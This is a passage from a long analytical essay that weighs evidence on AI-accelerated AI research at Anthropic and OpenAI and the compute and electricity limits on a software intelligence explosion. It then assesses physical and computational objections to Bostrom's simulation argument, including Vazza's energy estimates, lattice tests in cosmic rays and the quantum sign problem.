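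AI software may have much lower returns than chips, and chip companies also increased their spending on equipment, which a count of researchers leaves out. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who found it possible, on mixed evidence, that software meets the condition. Thorstad's objection about difficulty is therefore not decisive by itself. It is stronger if computing power is fixed, because extra labour then adds less research effort to offset the growing difficulty.

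Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. It gives this a 10–40% chance despite bottlenecks. Better algorithms have recently made training about three times as efficient each year, and at that rate the gain would take about ten and a half years. Achieving it in one year would require progress to average more than ten times its present pace, even if new ideas did not get harder to find. If labour and computing power have equal weights, that pace is impossible with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 and barely possible with one of 0.83, even with a thousand times the labour.

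### Acceleration at Anthropic

By 2026 there was direct evidence from inside AI companies. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

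The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

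A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing used to train it. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the elasticity is 1, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
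3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By October 2026, Cotra estimates, this had raised the requirement to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which agrees surprisingly well. This is still weak evidence about the elasticity, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. A twelvefold increase in labour with fixed chips would speed up algorithmic progress 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.5-fold at 0.7 and 3.5-fold at 1. Even if the staff are right, Cotra's range of two to three is too wide to tell these elasticities apart with any confidence.

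METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a real problem for the view that a chip shortage would almost immediately cancel out the benefits of AI researchers. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding most directly relevant to computing as a limit.

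Training computing is also different from the computing used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive should give them more chips to test their ideas. The calculation uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

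If labour and research computing grow by the same factor, computing accounts for 45% of their combined effect. Dividing METR's 80% in this proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to additional research computing, leaving 20% for other causes. One researcher METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

Tadepalli's split assumes that Anthropic could keep adding research computing at a constant cost. If chips became more expensive as it bought more, or if it had to divert them from paying customers, it would have added fewer, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. On Tadepalli's numbers, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional computing rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled.

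METR and Tadepalli may agree more than their percentages suggest. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made researchers more productive, then in an important sense AI caused the whole increase. But a software-only explosion would have to happen without additional chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling labour and research computing together doubles the pace of software progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Anthropic's experience shows that AI can speed up AI research while hardware is growing, but not how far the speed-up would go if hardware stopped growing.

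Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the elasticity and the returns to research. The first column of the table shows a tenfold increase in labour, at which the possible futures still differ little.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code used to run models for customers.

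Such unevenness limits the overall speed-up. If AI did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast, however many copies of the AI were available. Completing 46% of tasks isn't the same as doing 46% of the work, since companies choose which tasks to give to agents and the hardest steps may take longest. But the example shows how human labour can be the bottleneck even when AI labour is plentiful, as in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

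OpenAI's data also show how much computing researchers now use to run AI assistants. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and some used up to $23,000. Latent.Space gave a price of under $6 an hour for GPT-6 Astra, so $2,400 buys at least 400 hours of an agent's time, or about 17 agents working day and night. A company can therefore already give each researcher a small team of AI workers, but its useful labour grows by less than a factor of 17 because agents fail at many tasks and people have to check their work.

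These figures can't show whether experiments are short of chips. To find out, a company would have to give comparable teams different amounts of experiment computing and AI labour, then compare how much each team improved its algorithms. Even good monthly observational data on research computing would be better than the fixed one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to use. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

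### Chips, memory and electricity

Companies keep adding hardware, so the software-only case is partly a thought experiment. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two further feedback loops, in which AI can also improve chip designs and build more chip factories. Both are slower than the software loop because they involve factories, machinery and power plants. A new algorithm can be in use within days, but a new chip must first be designed, manufactured and installed.

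In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the pace, so the maximum pace rises in proportion to the number of chips. The world's AI computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply both computing power and the maximum pace by about 46.

But much of this growth would only keep progress at its usual pace. Computing was already growing quickly before AI contributed much to research, and companies needed that growth to maintain progress because ideas were getting harder to find. The extra chips help even less if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, because the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same when training runs grow as fast as the stock of chips.

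Limited electricity may keep growth from continuing at its recent rate. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, twice as much as now. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. The agency says the limits include delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and some will never be built.

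Three quarters of 500 terawatt-hours a year is an average of about 43 gigawatts, enough for roughly 60 million H100s if all of it went to the processors. Cooling and other equipment would reduce that number. More efficient chips would increase it, perhaps eightfold by 2030 if efficiency keeps improving at its past pace. This would be enough for between 60 million and 500 million AI researchers if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or between 60,000 and 500,000 if each needs 10^18. These are totals for the whole world, and companies will use most of the chips to serve customers and train models.

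A single company would find a very large increase much harder. The cluster that can run 120,000 researchers at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 80 megawatts for its processors if built from H100s. A cluster of the same chips a thousand times as large would need 80 gigawatts, about 70% of the average power that the agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. With chips eight times as efficient, it would need 10 gigawatts, still the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

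Memory could also limit growth. An AI system needs its parameters in fast memory while it runs. Many copies can share one set of parameters, so they need much less memory than separate brain emulations, but each copy also has to store its own work in progress. The memory shortage the agency reports could therefore limit the number of AI systems doing research, even where there are enough arithmetic units.

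### A margin of two orders of magnitude

For the company with 1,000 human researchers, having 120,000 AI researchers is a margin of about two orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's computing power alone spans four orders of magnitude. Improving conventional chips to their physical limit would widen the company's margin by a little over two orders of magnitude, but not this decade. Bostrom's planet-sized computer had a margin of five to six orders of magnitude, even with conventional chips and no more power than a planet can radiate.

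The margin is so small that moderate errors in the assumptions change the conclusion. In the example where the company divides its chips between AI researchers and experiments, an elasticity of 0.83 allows a 3.5-fold increase in the pace of progress. If each AI researcher needs ten times as much computing as assumed, the best possible increase falls to about 1.7-fold. Lowering the elasticity to 0.5 has the same effect.

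The elasticity matters much less over long periods, because it limits progress only while computing is scarce. A value of 0.5 would make a sudden software-only explosion this decade very unlikely, but it would be no obstacle to a civilisation with thousands of years to build more computers. Bostrom's argument doesn't require faster progress than that.

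## Physical calculations of the cost of simulating the Earth

Bostrom's estimates of the computing needed for an ancestor simulation count only the brains, because he assumes that simulating the world around them would add little. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Vazza (2025) tried to calculate the resources needed to simulate that world. He concluded that no civilisation in a universe like ours could simulate even a coarse version of the Earth. His calculations strongly suggest that simulating a whole planet continuously in fine detail is not feasible. Bostrom never proposed doing that, so the dispute is about whether a convincing world requires it.

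### Three levels of detail

Vazza begins with the holographic principle, under which a region's surface area, not its volume, limits how much information it can hold. The limit is about one bit per Planck area, a square with sides of one Planck length (1.6 × 10^-35 metres). The Planck length is the finest scale in known physics, far smaller than anything experiments can measure.

He calculates his figures from the Bekenstein bound, which depends on a region's energy and radius. He writes this bound as if it were equal to the limit based on area, but the two are equal only for a black hole. For the Earth, the area limit is about 7 × 10^83 bits, roughly 700 million times the figure he uses.

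He then assumes that encoding each bit takes at least as much energy as the Landauer limit at 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. This is about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules.

| What the computer simulates | Smallest length (metres) | Bits | Energy to encode them (joules) | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 | 3 × 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe |
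| Earth, Planck scale | 1.6 × 10^-35 | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.5 × 10^52 | About 140,000 Suns turned entirely into energy |
| Earth, neutrino scale | 1.2 × 10^-23 | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

Vazza assumes that each step of the simulation uses about as much energy as the initial encoding. At the Planck scale, about ten million steps would use up the energy of the whole Milky Way, which he puts at 1.3 trillion Suns. If each step covered the time light takes to cross a Planck length, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, ten million steps would simulate less than 10^-36 seconds of the Earth's history.

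He arrived at the neutrino scale by looking for the coarsest resolution that would still agree with what people have observed, in an attempt to be generous to the simulators. The Large Hadron Collider probes lengths of around 10^-18 metres, but only inside a ring 27 kilometres long. The most energetic cosmic rays correspond to about 10^-26 metres, but they break up in the atmosphere. Earthquake waves show the planet's deep interior only to within about 100 kilometres, but neutrinos from distant galaxies require a much finer simulation of it because they pass right through the Earth. The most energetic one detected so far had about 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10^-23 metres by the formula λ = hc/E.

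To get the number of bits, Vazza scaled down the Planck-scale figure by the ratio of the two areas:

9.8 × 10^74 × (1.6 × 10^-35 ÷ 1.2 × 10^-23)² ≈ 1.65 × 10^51

### Why the coarse Earth still fails

Vazza grants that an advanced civilisation could obtain the energy in two minutes of sunlight, but running the simulation is a problem. He says that to follow the neutrino, each time step can last only as long as light takes to cross one wavelength, or 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds. Simulating one second therefore takes about 2.4 × 10^31 steps.

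For the computer he chose a black hole, the fastest machine that Lloyd's limits allow for a given amount of data. The smallest one that could hold 1.65 × 10^51 bits would have a mass of about 9 × 10^17 kilograms and a radius of 1.3 billionths of a metre. Its speed depends on its temperature. At about 140,000 K, the temperature of its own radiation, it could perform 8 × 10^15 operations per bit per second. If matter were falling in and heating it to around ten million K, it could perform 5.6 × 10^17. At one operation per bit per step, the hotter machine needs

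2.4 × 10^31 ÷ 5.6 × 10^17 ≈ 4.2 × 10^13 seconds

to simulate one second. That is about 1.3 million years (the 14 million in the paper is a slip in converting the units). The cooler machine needs about 100 million years.

Vazza estimates that running the simulation in real time would take 10^66 to 10^68 watts, far more than all the stars in the visible universe emit. His inputs seem to give about a twentieth of that, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The table leads to the same conclusion more simply. If each step takes 4.3 × 10^28 joules, a simulated second takes about 10^60 joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of four or five Milky Ways into energy.

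He also tried a much longer time step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. The black hole would then need minutes to hours for each simulated second. He gives the power as 10^37 to 10^40 watts, and compares the upper figure to a bright quasar. These power figures appear to be mistakenly low, because erasing 1.65 × 10^51 bits 10^20 times a second, at the temperatures he assumes, would take more than 10^53 watts.

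### How much depends on the assumptions

The Bekenstein bound is the maximum amount of information that a region could hold, and the region may hold far less. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so the Planck-scale figure allows about 10^25 bits per atom. Nothing known about rock or seawater requires that many bits to describe.

The neutrino-scale figure of 1.65 × 10^51 bits is much smaller, at about 16 bits per atom, but it doesn't correspond to any particular way of simulating the planet. A grid with a spacing of 1.2 × 10^-23 metres would have about 6 × 10^89 cells inside the Earth, so this figure would provide one bit for roughly every 10^38 cells. Vazza calls the scaling conservative, which is true if it is taken as a count of the bits a grid would need.

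He concedes that a system's behaviour may take fewer bits to describe than the bound allows. He had earlier found that about 4 × 10^16 bits could encode the statistical evolution of the cosmic web, the large-scale pattern of galaxies, compared with 3.5 × 10^124 for everything in the visible universe. He still thinks it implausible that his totals could fall by several orders of magnitude, because an error-free simulation has to include every scale. However, a simulation doesn't need to be error-free if the people in it can't see most of the errors.

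The time step of 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds is harder to defend. Physicists can use the probability that a neutrino collides with something inside the Earth to calculate how many get through, without following each one wavelength by wavelength. Almost all of them pass through without affecting anything. A simulator could use the same shortcut, which would make such a short time step unnecessary.

Vazza also counts the energy needed to erase every bit at every step. In a footnote he acknowledges reversible computing, but says that error correction and operations such as AND make some erasure unavoidable. Reversible gates can perform AND, however. The basic laws of physics don't lose information, so a program that follows them exactly doesn't have to lose any.

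Error correction is a better reason to assume that each operation uses energy. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) finds that, when a computation has to correct its errors, the physical memory it requires grows in proportion to the number of logical operations. The energy per operation could be very small if errors are rare. But even if the computer had to erase only one bit per ten billion operations, simulating one second of the neutrino-scale Earth would still take as much energy as nearly a million Suns give off in ten billion years. Reversible computing therefore can't make this version of the simulation feasible unless errors are far rarer than that.

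A simulation also does not have to run in real time, since the people inside would not notice if it ran slowly. But at a slowdown of 4 × 10^13, one simulated year takes 42 trillion years. A bigger computer would help to some extent. Vazza fixed its size at the smallest black hole that could store the data, but the maximum number of operations per second grows with mass. By Lloyd's limit, a machine with the mass of about 37 Suns could perform enough operations for real time. The obstacle would then be sending signals between its parts, because light travels only 1.2 × 10^-23 metres in one step.

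Much of the objection still applies to a less detailed simulation. Suppose the simulator ignores neutrinos, keeps 16 bits for each atom, and updates those bits every 10^-15 seconds, a typical step in simulations of molecules. Simulating one second of the Earth then takes about 1.6 × 10^66 operations. Simulating the brains of eight billion people for one second takes 8 × 10^26 operations, at the high end of Bostrom's range. His planet-sized computer, at 10^42 operations per second, would need about 5 × 10^16 years to simulate one second of the Earth.

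The conclusion against simulating the whole planet is well supported, even though some of the steps leading to it are not. Bostrom's multiplication, once corrected, gives 1.5 × 10^37 operations per history. By his estimate, one machine running for a year could perform a little over twelve orders of magnitude more than that. Following every atom in the Earth would take 39 orders of magnitude more operations than simulating the brains, so the simulation argument works only if the simulators leave out nearly all of the physics.

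### Computing only what people notice

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a simulation needs only enough detail to keep the simulated people, "interacting in normal human ways with their simulated environment", from noticing anything irregular. Large objects in inhabited places may need continuous simulation, but microscopic detail can be filled in when somebody looks, because an observer usually cannot check whether what a microscope shows is consistent with the unobserved parts.

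This stops working when people build something that relies on unobserved microscopic events and then check the result. Bostrom therefore made an exception for computers, because their users can often tell whether an answer is right without watching the circuits. He thought the exception would add little computation at present, but noted that simulating people's machines might eventually take more than simulating their brains.

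On-demand rendering also requires the simulator to know when to supply detail. Bostrom suggests that it could track what everyone believes, since their brains are part of the program, and see when someone is about to make an observation. If it still made a mistake, it could edit the memories of anyone who noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun that part.

Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point", and cites Vazza as his example. He compares a partial simulation to computer games, which usually draw only what a player can see and can generate new landscape as the player reaches it. He expects superintelligent AI to do this far better, inventing details and repairing inconsistencies as the simulation runs.

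He also points out that brains produce dreams that seem real to the dreamer. But dreamers rarely measure anything twice or compare results with other people, so this shows that a sleeping brain is easy to convince, not that scientists in a laboratory would be.

Bostrom argues that even if the simulators' physics allowed computers powerful enough for a complete simulation, they could run a far larger number of simplified ones with the same computing power. Most simulated people would therefore live in simplified ones.

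Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar case in a commentary on Vazza's paper, published in the same journal under the same title. In their companion essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept his three conclusions as probably correct but argue that they apply to the wrong hypothesis. In their view, the simulator has to produce experience, which doesn't require simulating every molecule. A wall in a video game, for example, stops a car without containing any molecules. The simulation only has to be locally coherent. When an experimenter makes an electron drop to a lower energy level, a photon must appear, but no electron has to exist until someone performs the experiment.

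The essay goes too far when it says that Bostrom's argument depends on the philosophy of mind and not on astrophysics. Even if computers can be conscious, each simulation has to use few enough resources for a very large number of them to be run, and physical limits bear heavily on whether that is possible. The essay also cites an estimate that people process only about 10 bits a second, but that figure measures how quickly people use information in what they do, not how much computation it takes to work out a consistent answer to whatever they decide to investigate next.

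### Shared experience and experiments

Vazza anticipated part of this reply. He agrees that physics doesn't obviously rule out simulating one person's brain and feeding it a detailed hallucination. But he argues that the hallucinations of many people would have to agree, which requires a consistent model of the world. Once some of those people start doing physics, that model "quickly escalates" into a simulation of the Earth down to very small scales. The only alternative he mentions is that scientists might be unconscious characters who follow a script and report fake measurements.

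Experiments make the simulator's job harder. If two laboratories measure the same property of a material, their results have to match each other and any repeat of the measurement ten years later. The simulator therefore has to store what people have observed and apply the same laws everywhere. But the published record of an experiment contains far less information than a description of every atom in the apparatus. For example, a neutrino detector records flashes of light, and a program could produce flashes with the right pattern and frequency without simulating the thousands of kilometres of rock that the neutrino supposedly crossed.

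Vazza leaves the universe beyond the Earth out of his estimate by assuming that the simulator can give astronomers fake data for a "modest amount" of extra computing. He doesn't explain why fake data would be good enough for a telescope but not for a neutrino detector. This seems to be the weakest point in his argument, because neutrinos are the only reason his coarse simulation of the Earth needs such extreme resolution.

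Edge and Brown's companion essay fairly objects that the escalation is asserted without argument. But neither the essay nor Bostrom calculates how much computation local coherence would require. Some observations are easy to fake, such as a point of light in the sky. Others depend on an enormous number of interacting parts, and a simulator might find no way to get them right with less computation than simulating the parts. How common such cases are is a question for computing theory, and the Bekenstein bound can't settle it.

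Vazza (2026) replied to the commentary on the social network Mastodon. He stood by his result, said that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and attributed the disagreement to a "clash of scholar cultures". He had not found a way to test the version with a single hallucinating mind, or versions in which the simulators live in an entirely different kind of universe.

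Vazza also randomly generated a million universes with our laws but different physical constants, letting each of six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, vary over 40 orders of magnitude. He looked for universes that could run the neutrino-scale Earth in real time on the equivalent of a gigawatt, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. Some could, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude.

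The companion essay treats this as a major concession. It leaves open the possibility that we are simulated, but gives little support to the simulation argument, which uses our own physics to estimate what a civilisation like ours could eventually build. Bostrom defends this starting point by saying that if we are not in a simulation, our evidence about physics is reliable, and if we are, his third alternative is already true. Simulators with unknown physics might have unlimited computing power or none to spare, so we can't use them to estimate how many simulations there are.

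The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that nobody in a universe with our physics could compute the whole Earth at these resolutions, and Bostrom had already called doing so for the whole universe infeasible in 2003. They disagree about how much of the Earth a simulator has to compute, and neither has estimated it. The difficulty of simulating the Earth hardly affects the other arguments about digital minds, because AIs can do research without a simulated planet and emulated people could live in a world that was not designed to seem real.

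### Looking for a lattice in cosmic rays

If simulators did compute physics everywhere, their method might leave traces. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) based their idea of such a method on one from their own field. Physicists simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together by replacing continuous space and time with a lattice, a regular grid of points. These simulations cover boxes only a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10^-15 metres), with points roughly a tenth of a femtometre apart.

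The computing required grows roughly as L^5/b^6, where L is the width of the box and b is the spacing. Enlarging a box from five femtometres to one metre at the same spacing would therefore take about 3 × 10^71 times as much computing. Beane and colleagues extrapolated past growth to boxes of that size, and acknowledged that this assumes something like Moore's law continues. Computing would reach its physical limits long before it grew that much.

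Their test doesn't depend on the extrapolation. On a cubic lattice, a particle moving along the grid lines has a slightly different energy from one moving diagonally with the same momentum. The difference is far too small to notice unless the particle's wavelength is close to the lattice spacing, so the best particles to test are the most energetic ones known.

Cosmic rays limit how widely spaced the lattice of a simulated universe could be. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that protons with more than about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts should lose energy by colliding with the background radiation, so few should reach us above that energy. Physicists call this the GZK cutoff. A lattice would also impose a maximum energy, which is lower for wider spacings. Since cosmic rays do become scarce near the expected cutoff, Beane and colleagues concluded that any lattice spacing must be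 no more than about 10^-27 metres. If the lattice caused the cutoff, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

They also looked for a lattice's effects on the magnetism of electrons and muons, which are similar to electrons but heavier. The limits from those measurements are hundreds to thousands of times weaker.

Failing to find the pattern would tell us very little. If the lattice spacing were much smaller than 10^-27 metres, collisions with the background radiation would keep cosmic rays below the energy needed to reveal the lattice. Beane and colleagues also assumed the crudest form of lattice calculation. Physicists already use improved versions that remove many of the errors, and they wrote that probably only the very earliest universe simulations would lack these improvements. Finding the pattern would be remarkable,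 but it wouldn't prove that the universe is a simulation, because a field filling space and pointing in one direction could also make physics depend on direction.

Bostrom doubts that simulators would use a uniform lattice, and thinks they could alter the readings of any instrument that might expose them. He adds that a decisive test might be unwise, because simulators who wanted to study an undisturbed civilisation might shut down one that had discovered them.

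Even at the widest spacing that the cosmic rays allow, a uniform lattice covering only the Earth would also need about 10^102 points. This is 10^27 times the number of bits in Vazza's Planck-scale Earth, which he ruled out for anyone in a universe with our physics.

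## Computing theory on convincing worlds and nested simulations

A simulator that computes only what people notice still has to make all their observations agree. Vazza and Bostrom disagree about how much computing that takes. Computing theory can't settle this, but it helps separate observations that are easy to fake from those that are not. It also points to the extra computing needed if people in a simulated world build powerful computers and run their own simulations, which Bostrom left out of his multiplication.

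### Why a small output can need a large computation

Bostrom expected simulating the surroundings to take little computation, partly because the human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, reply that this figure measures only the size of the input, not the computation needed to produce it. By the same reasoning, they say, chess would be easy to solve because a game has only three possible results. Two bits can record whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but finding out which could mean searching an astronomical number of positions.

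So narrow senses don't guarantee that the surroundings take little computation to simulate. The surroundings could still take little, because a simulator needs the right answer only where somebody could notice a wrong one. If an oracle in a simulated world announced that perfect chess ends in a draw, people who couldn't do the search would be unable to show that it was wrong.

The difficulty is predicting which wrong answers people will notice. A simulator can compute an unobserved detail in advance and store it, which uses computing power even if nobody looks. Or it can generate the detail when someone looks, but then the detail must fit everything people have already recorded. This is like filling in a huge sudoku, where a wrong early guess may not produce a contradiction until much later. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every large puzzle of this kind.

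The computing needed for Bostrom's remedy, rerunning part of the simulation, depends on how soon people notice an inconsistency. Suppose nine out of ten simulated years contain one. If people always notice it within the year, the simulator needs an average of ten attempts per year, and the whole history takes ten times as much computing. That uses only one of the 12 orders of magnitude in Bostrom's margin. But if people notice inconsistencies only after 50 years, perhaps in an old ice core, the simulator has to rerun 50 years at a time, and only one attempt in 10^50 will succeed, which requires far more computing than the margin allows.

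### Chaos and the actual past

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, as they roughly do, they double about 180 times in a year and grow by a factor of 10^54. To predict the temperature on a particular day next year to within a degree, a forecaster would need to know today's temperatures to within 10^-54 of a degree. The extra arithmetic is manageable, since storing each number with 180 more bits makes up for 180 doublings, but nobody has measurements that precise.

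Posthumans therefore could not reproduce their own past exactly, however large their computers were. They would lack the necessary data, including the detailed states of brains that decayed long ago.

Chaos is much less of an obstacle to simulating a plausible past than to reproducing the actual one. A climate model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2050, but it can generate a realistic day of Paris weather, and people living inside the model would have no other weather to compare it with. Bostrom's argument requires only simulated people with experiences like ours, so a plausible history is enough.

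The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts that even this is easy. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) describes her objection that a program can't generally ignore physics on small scales and still get the large scales right. Climate models work at scales of tens of kilometres, but smaller events affect the weather everywhere else. Modellers approximate those events, and get the approximations about right only because they can check the results against observations. Hossenfelder also asks what algorithm could recognise conscious beings, work out their intentions and fill in the details without leaving an inconsistency.

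Nobody has written such an algorithm. But a civilisation simulating its own ancestors could check its approximations against its weather records. People inside the simulation could expose a bad approximation only by calculating what the small-scale physics implies and finding that the large-scale world behaves differently. Our scientists can't calculate the behaviour of a whole cloud from its molecules, so they wouldn't notice if a cloud behaved slightly differently from what the molecular physics implies. The accuracy a simulated world needs therefore depends partly on how much computing its inhabitants can do.

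### Processes without shortcuts

An astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without working through every day in between, but some other processes have no such shortcut. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Any computer program can run inside this grid. A general shortcut for predicting the grid would therefore speed up every program without limit, which computer scientists have proved is impossible. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it.

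A simulator has to carry out an irreducible process if people inside the simulation can also carry it out and compare the results. Computers are the obvious example, and Bostrom made an exception for them. Reproducing our computers' arithmetic would at present add only 0.01% to 10% to the computation needed to simulate our brains. If all the electricity that data centres use went to H100 processors, they would perform about 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, while simulating eight billion brains would take 8 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^26 operations per second by Bostrom's estimate.

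That could change soon. If all computing kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as AI computing power recently has, simulating our machines would take more computing than simulating our brains within about two to ten years. Electricity shortages may delay this, but simulating machines could quickly go from a negligible share of the computing, as it was in 2003, to the largest share.

A simulator would find it harder still to fake answers that people can check but couldn't have found themselves. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering the primes from their product is, as far as anyone knows, very hard for an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, and if people in a simulated world had one, they could confirm each answer by multiplying. The simulator could sometimes look up which primes somebody had chosen, but not for numbers whose factors nobody had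 ever known.

### Quantum systems

Quantum mechanics describes n particles, each with two possible states, by a list of 2^n numbers, one for each combination of states. For 50 particles, the list takes up about 18 petabytes, more than three times the memory of the supercomputer El Capitan. For 300 particles, it has 2 × 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would need 6 × 10^40 years to update each entry once. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out this exponential growth in 1981 and argued that simulating nature requires quantum machines.

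Physicists can often avoid the full list. Quantum Monte Carlo, which runs on ordinary computers despite its name, rewrites the quantum system as a set of weighted configurations and samples them in proportion to their weights. This works well if all the weights are positive. If some are negative or complex, those weights can't serve as probabilities, and the large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Physicists call this the sign problem. If the sum left after cancelling is a fraction s of the total size of the contributions, the number of samples needed grows as 1/s². If every added particle halves s, a system of 50 particles needs about 10^30 samples.

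Sometimes a change of variables makes all the weights positive. Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity*, proved that for certain systems no local change can do so, meaning one in which each new variable depends on only a few neighbouring particles. Their main example was the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which particles confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field conduct in steps given by simple fractions. The core of the proof is a contradiction:

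1. Assume that all the weights are positive. The matrix that carries the calculation from one step to the next then contains only real numbers.
2. The solutions of a real matrix come in mirror-image pairs. For every wave that travels one way along an edge of the material, there must be a matching wave that travels the other way along the same edge.
3. In these materials, waves on a given edge travel in only one direction. The assumption is therefore false.

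Some news outlets reported this as proof that we don't live in a simulation, which Ringel and Kovrizhin had not claimed. They had ruled out one family of methods and explicitly set aside non-local ones. In their preprint, *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (2017), they wrote that tensor networks, which have no sign problem, also run into difficulty with these states. That makes an easy classical method seem less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

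In *Because you asked* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that there were already more general reasons to think quantum mechanics is hard to simulate on ordinary computers. Most computer scientists believed this, but nobody had proved it by then, and a proof would also have to settle whether P differs from PSPACE, another famous open problem. He added that even a proof wouldn't show that our world is real, because the simulators could use a quantum computer.

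A quantum computer avoids the exponential growth in computing resources because it can represent n two-state particles with about n quantum bits. But it would still have to represent every particle in the simulation. Quantum computers therefore make it feasible to accurately simulate a quantum experiment in a laboratory, but not a whole planet.

Aaronson also remarked that a simulator with an ordinary computer could spend a trillion years on each second of our experience. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have proved that we aren't simulated. It is a weaker defence of Bostrom's argument, which depends on civilisations with physics like ours running very many simulations. When the computation required grows exponentially, even a trillion years might be far too little.

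Faking the results is a better defence. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard mention the fractional quantum Hall effect as something a simulator would have to get right, but experimenters observe it largely as an electrical measurement that settles on a simple fraction of a known constant. A program could output that number without simulating any electrons. Bostrom thinks simulators could alter data files as well as instrument readings.

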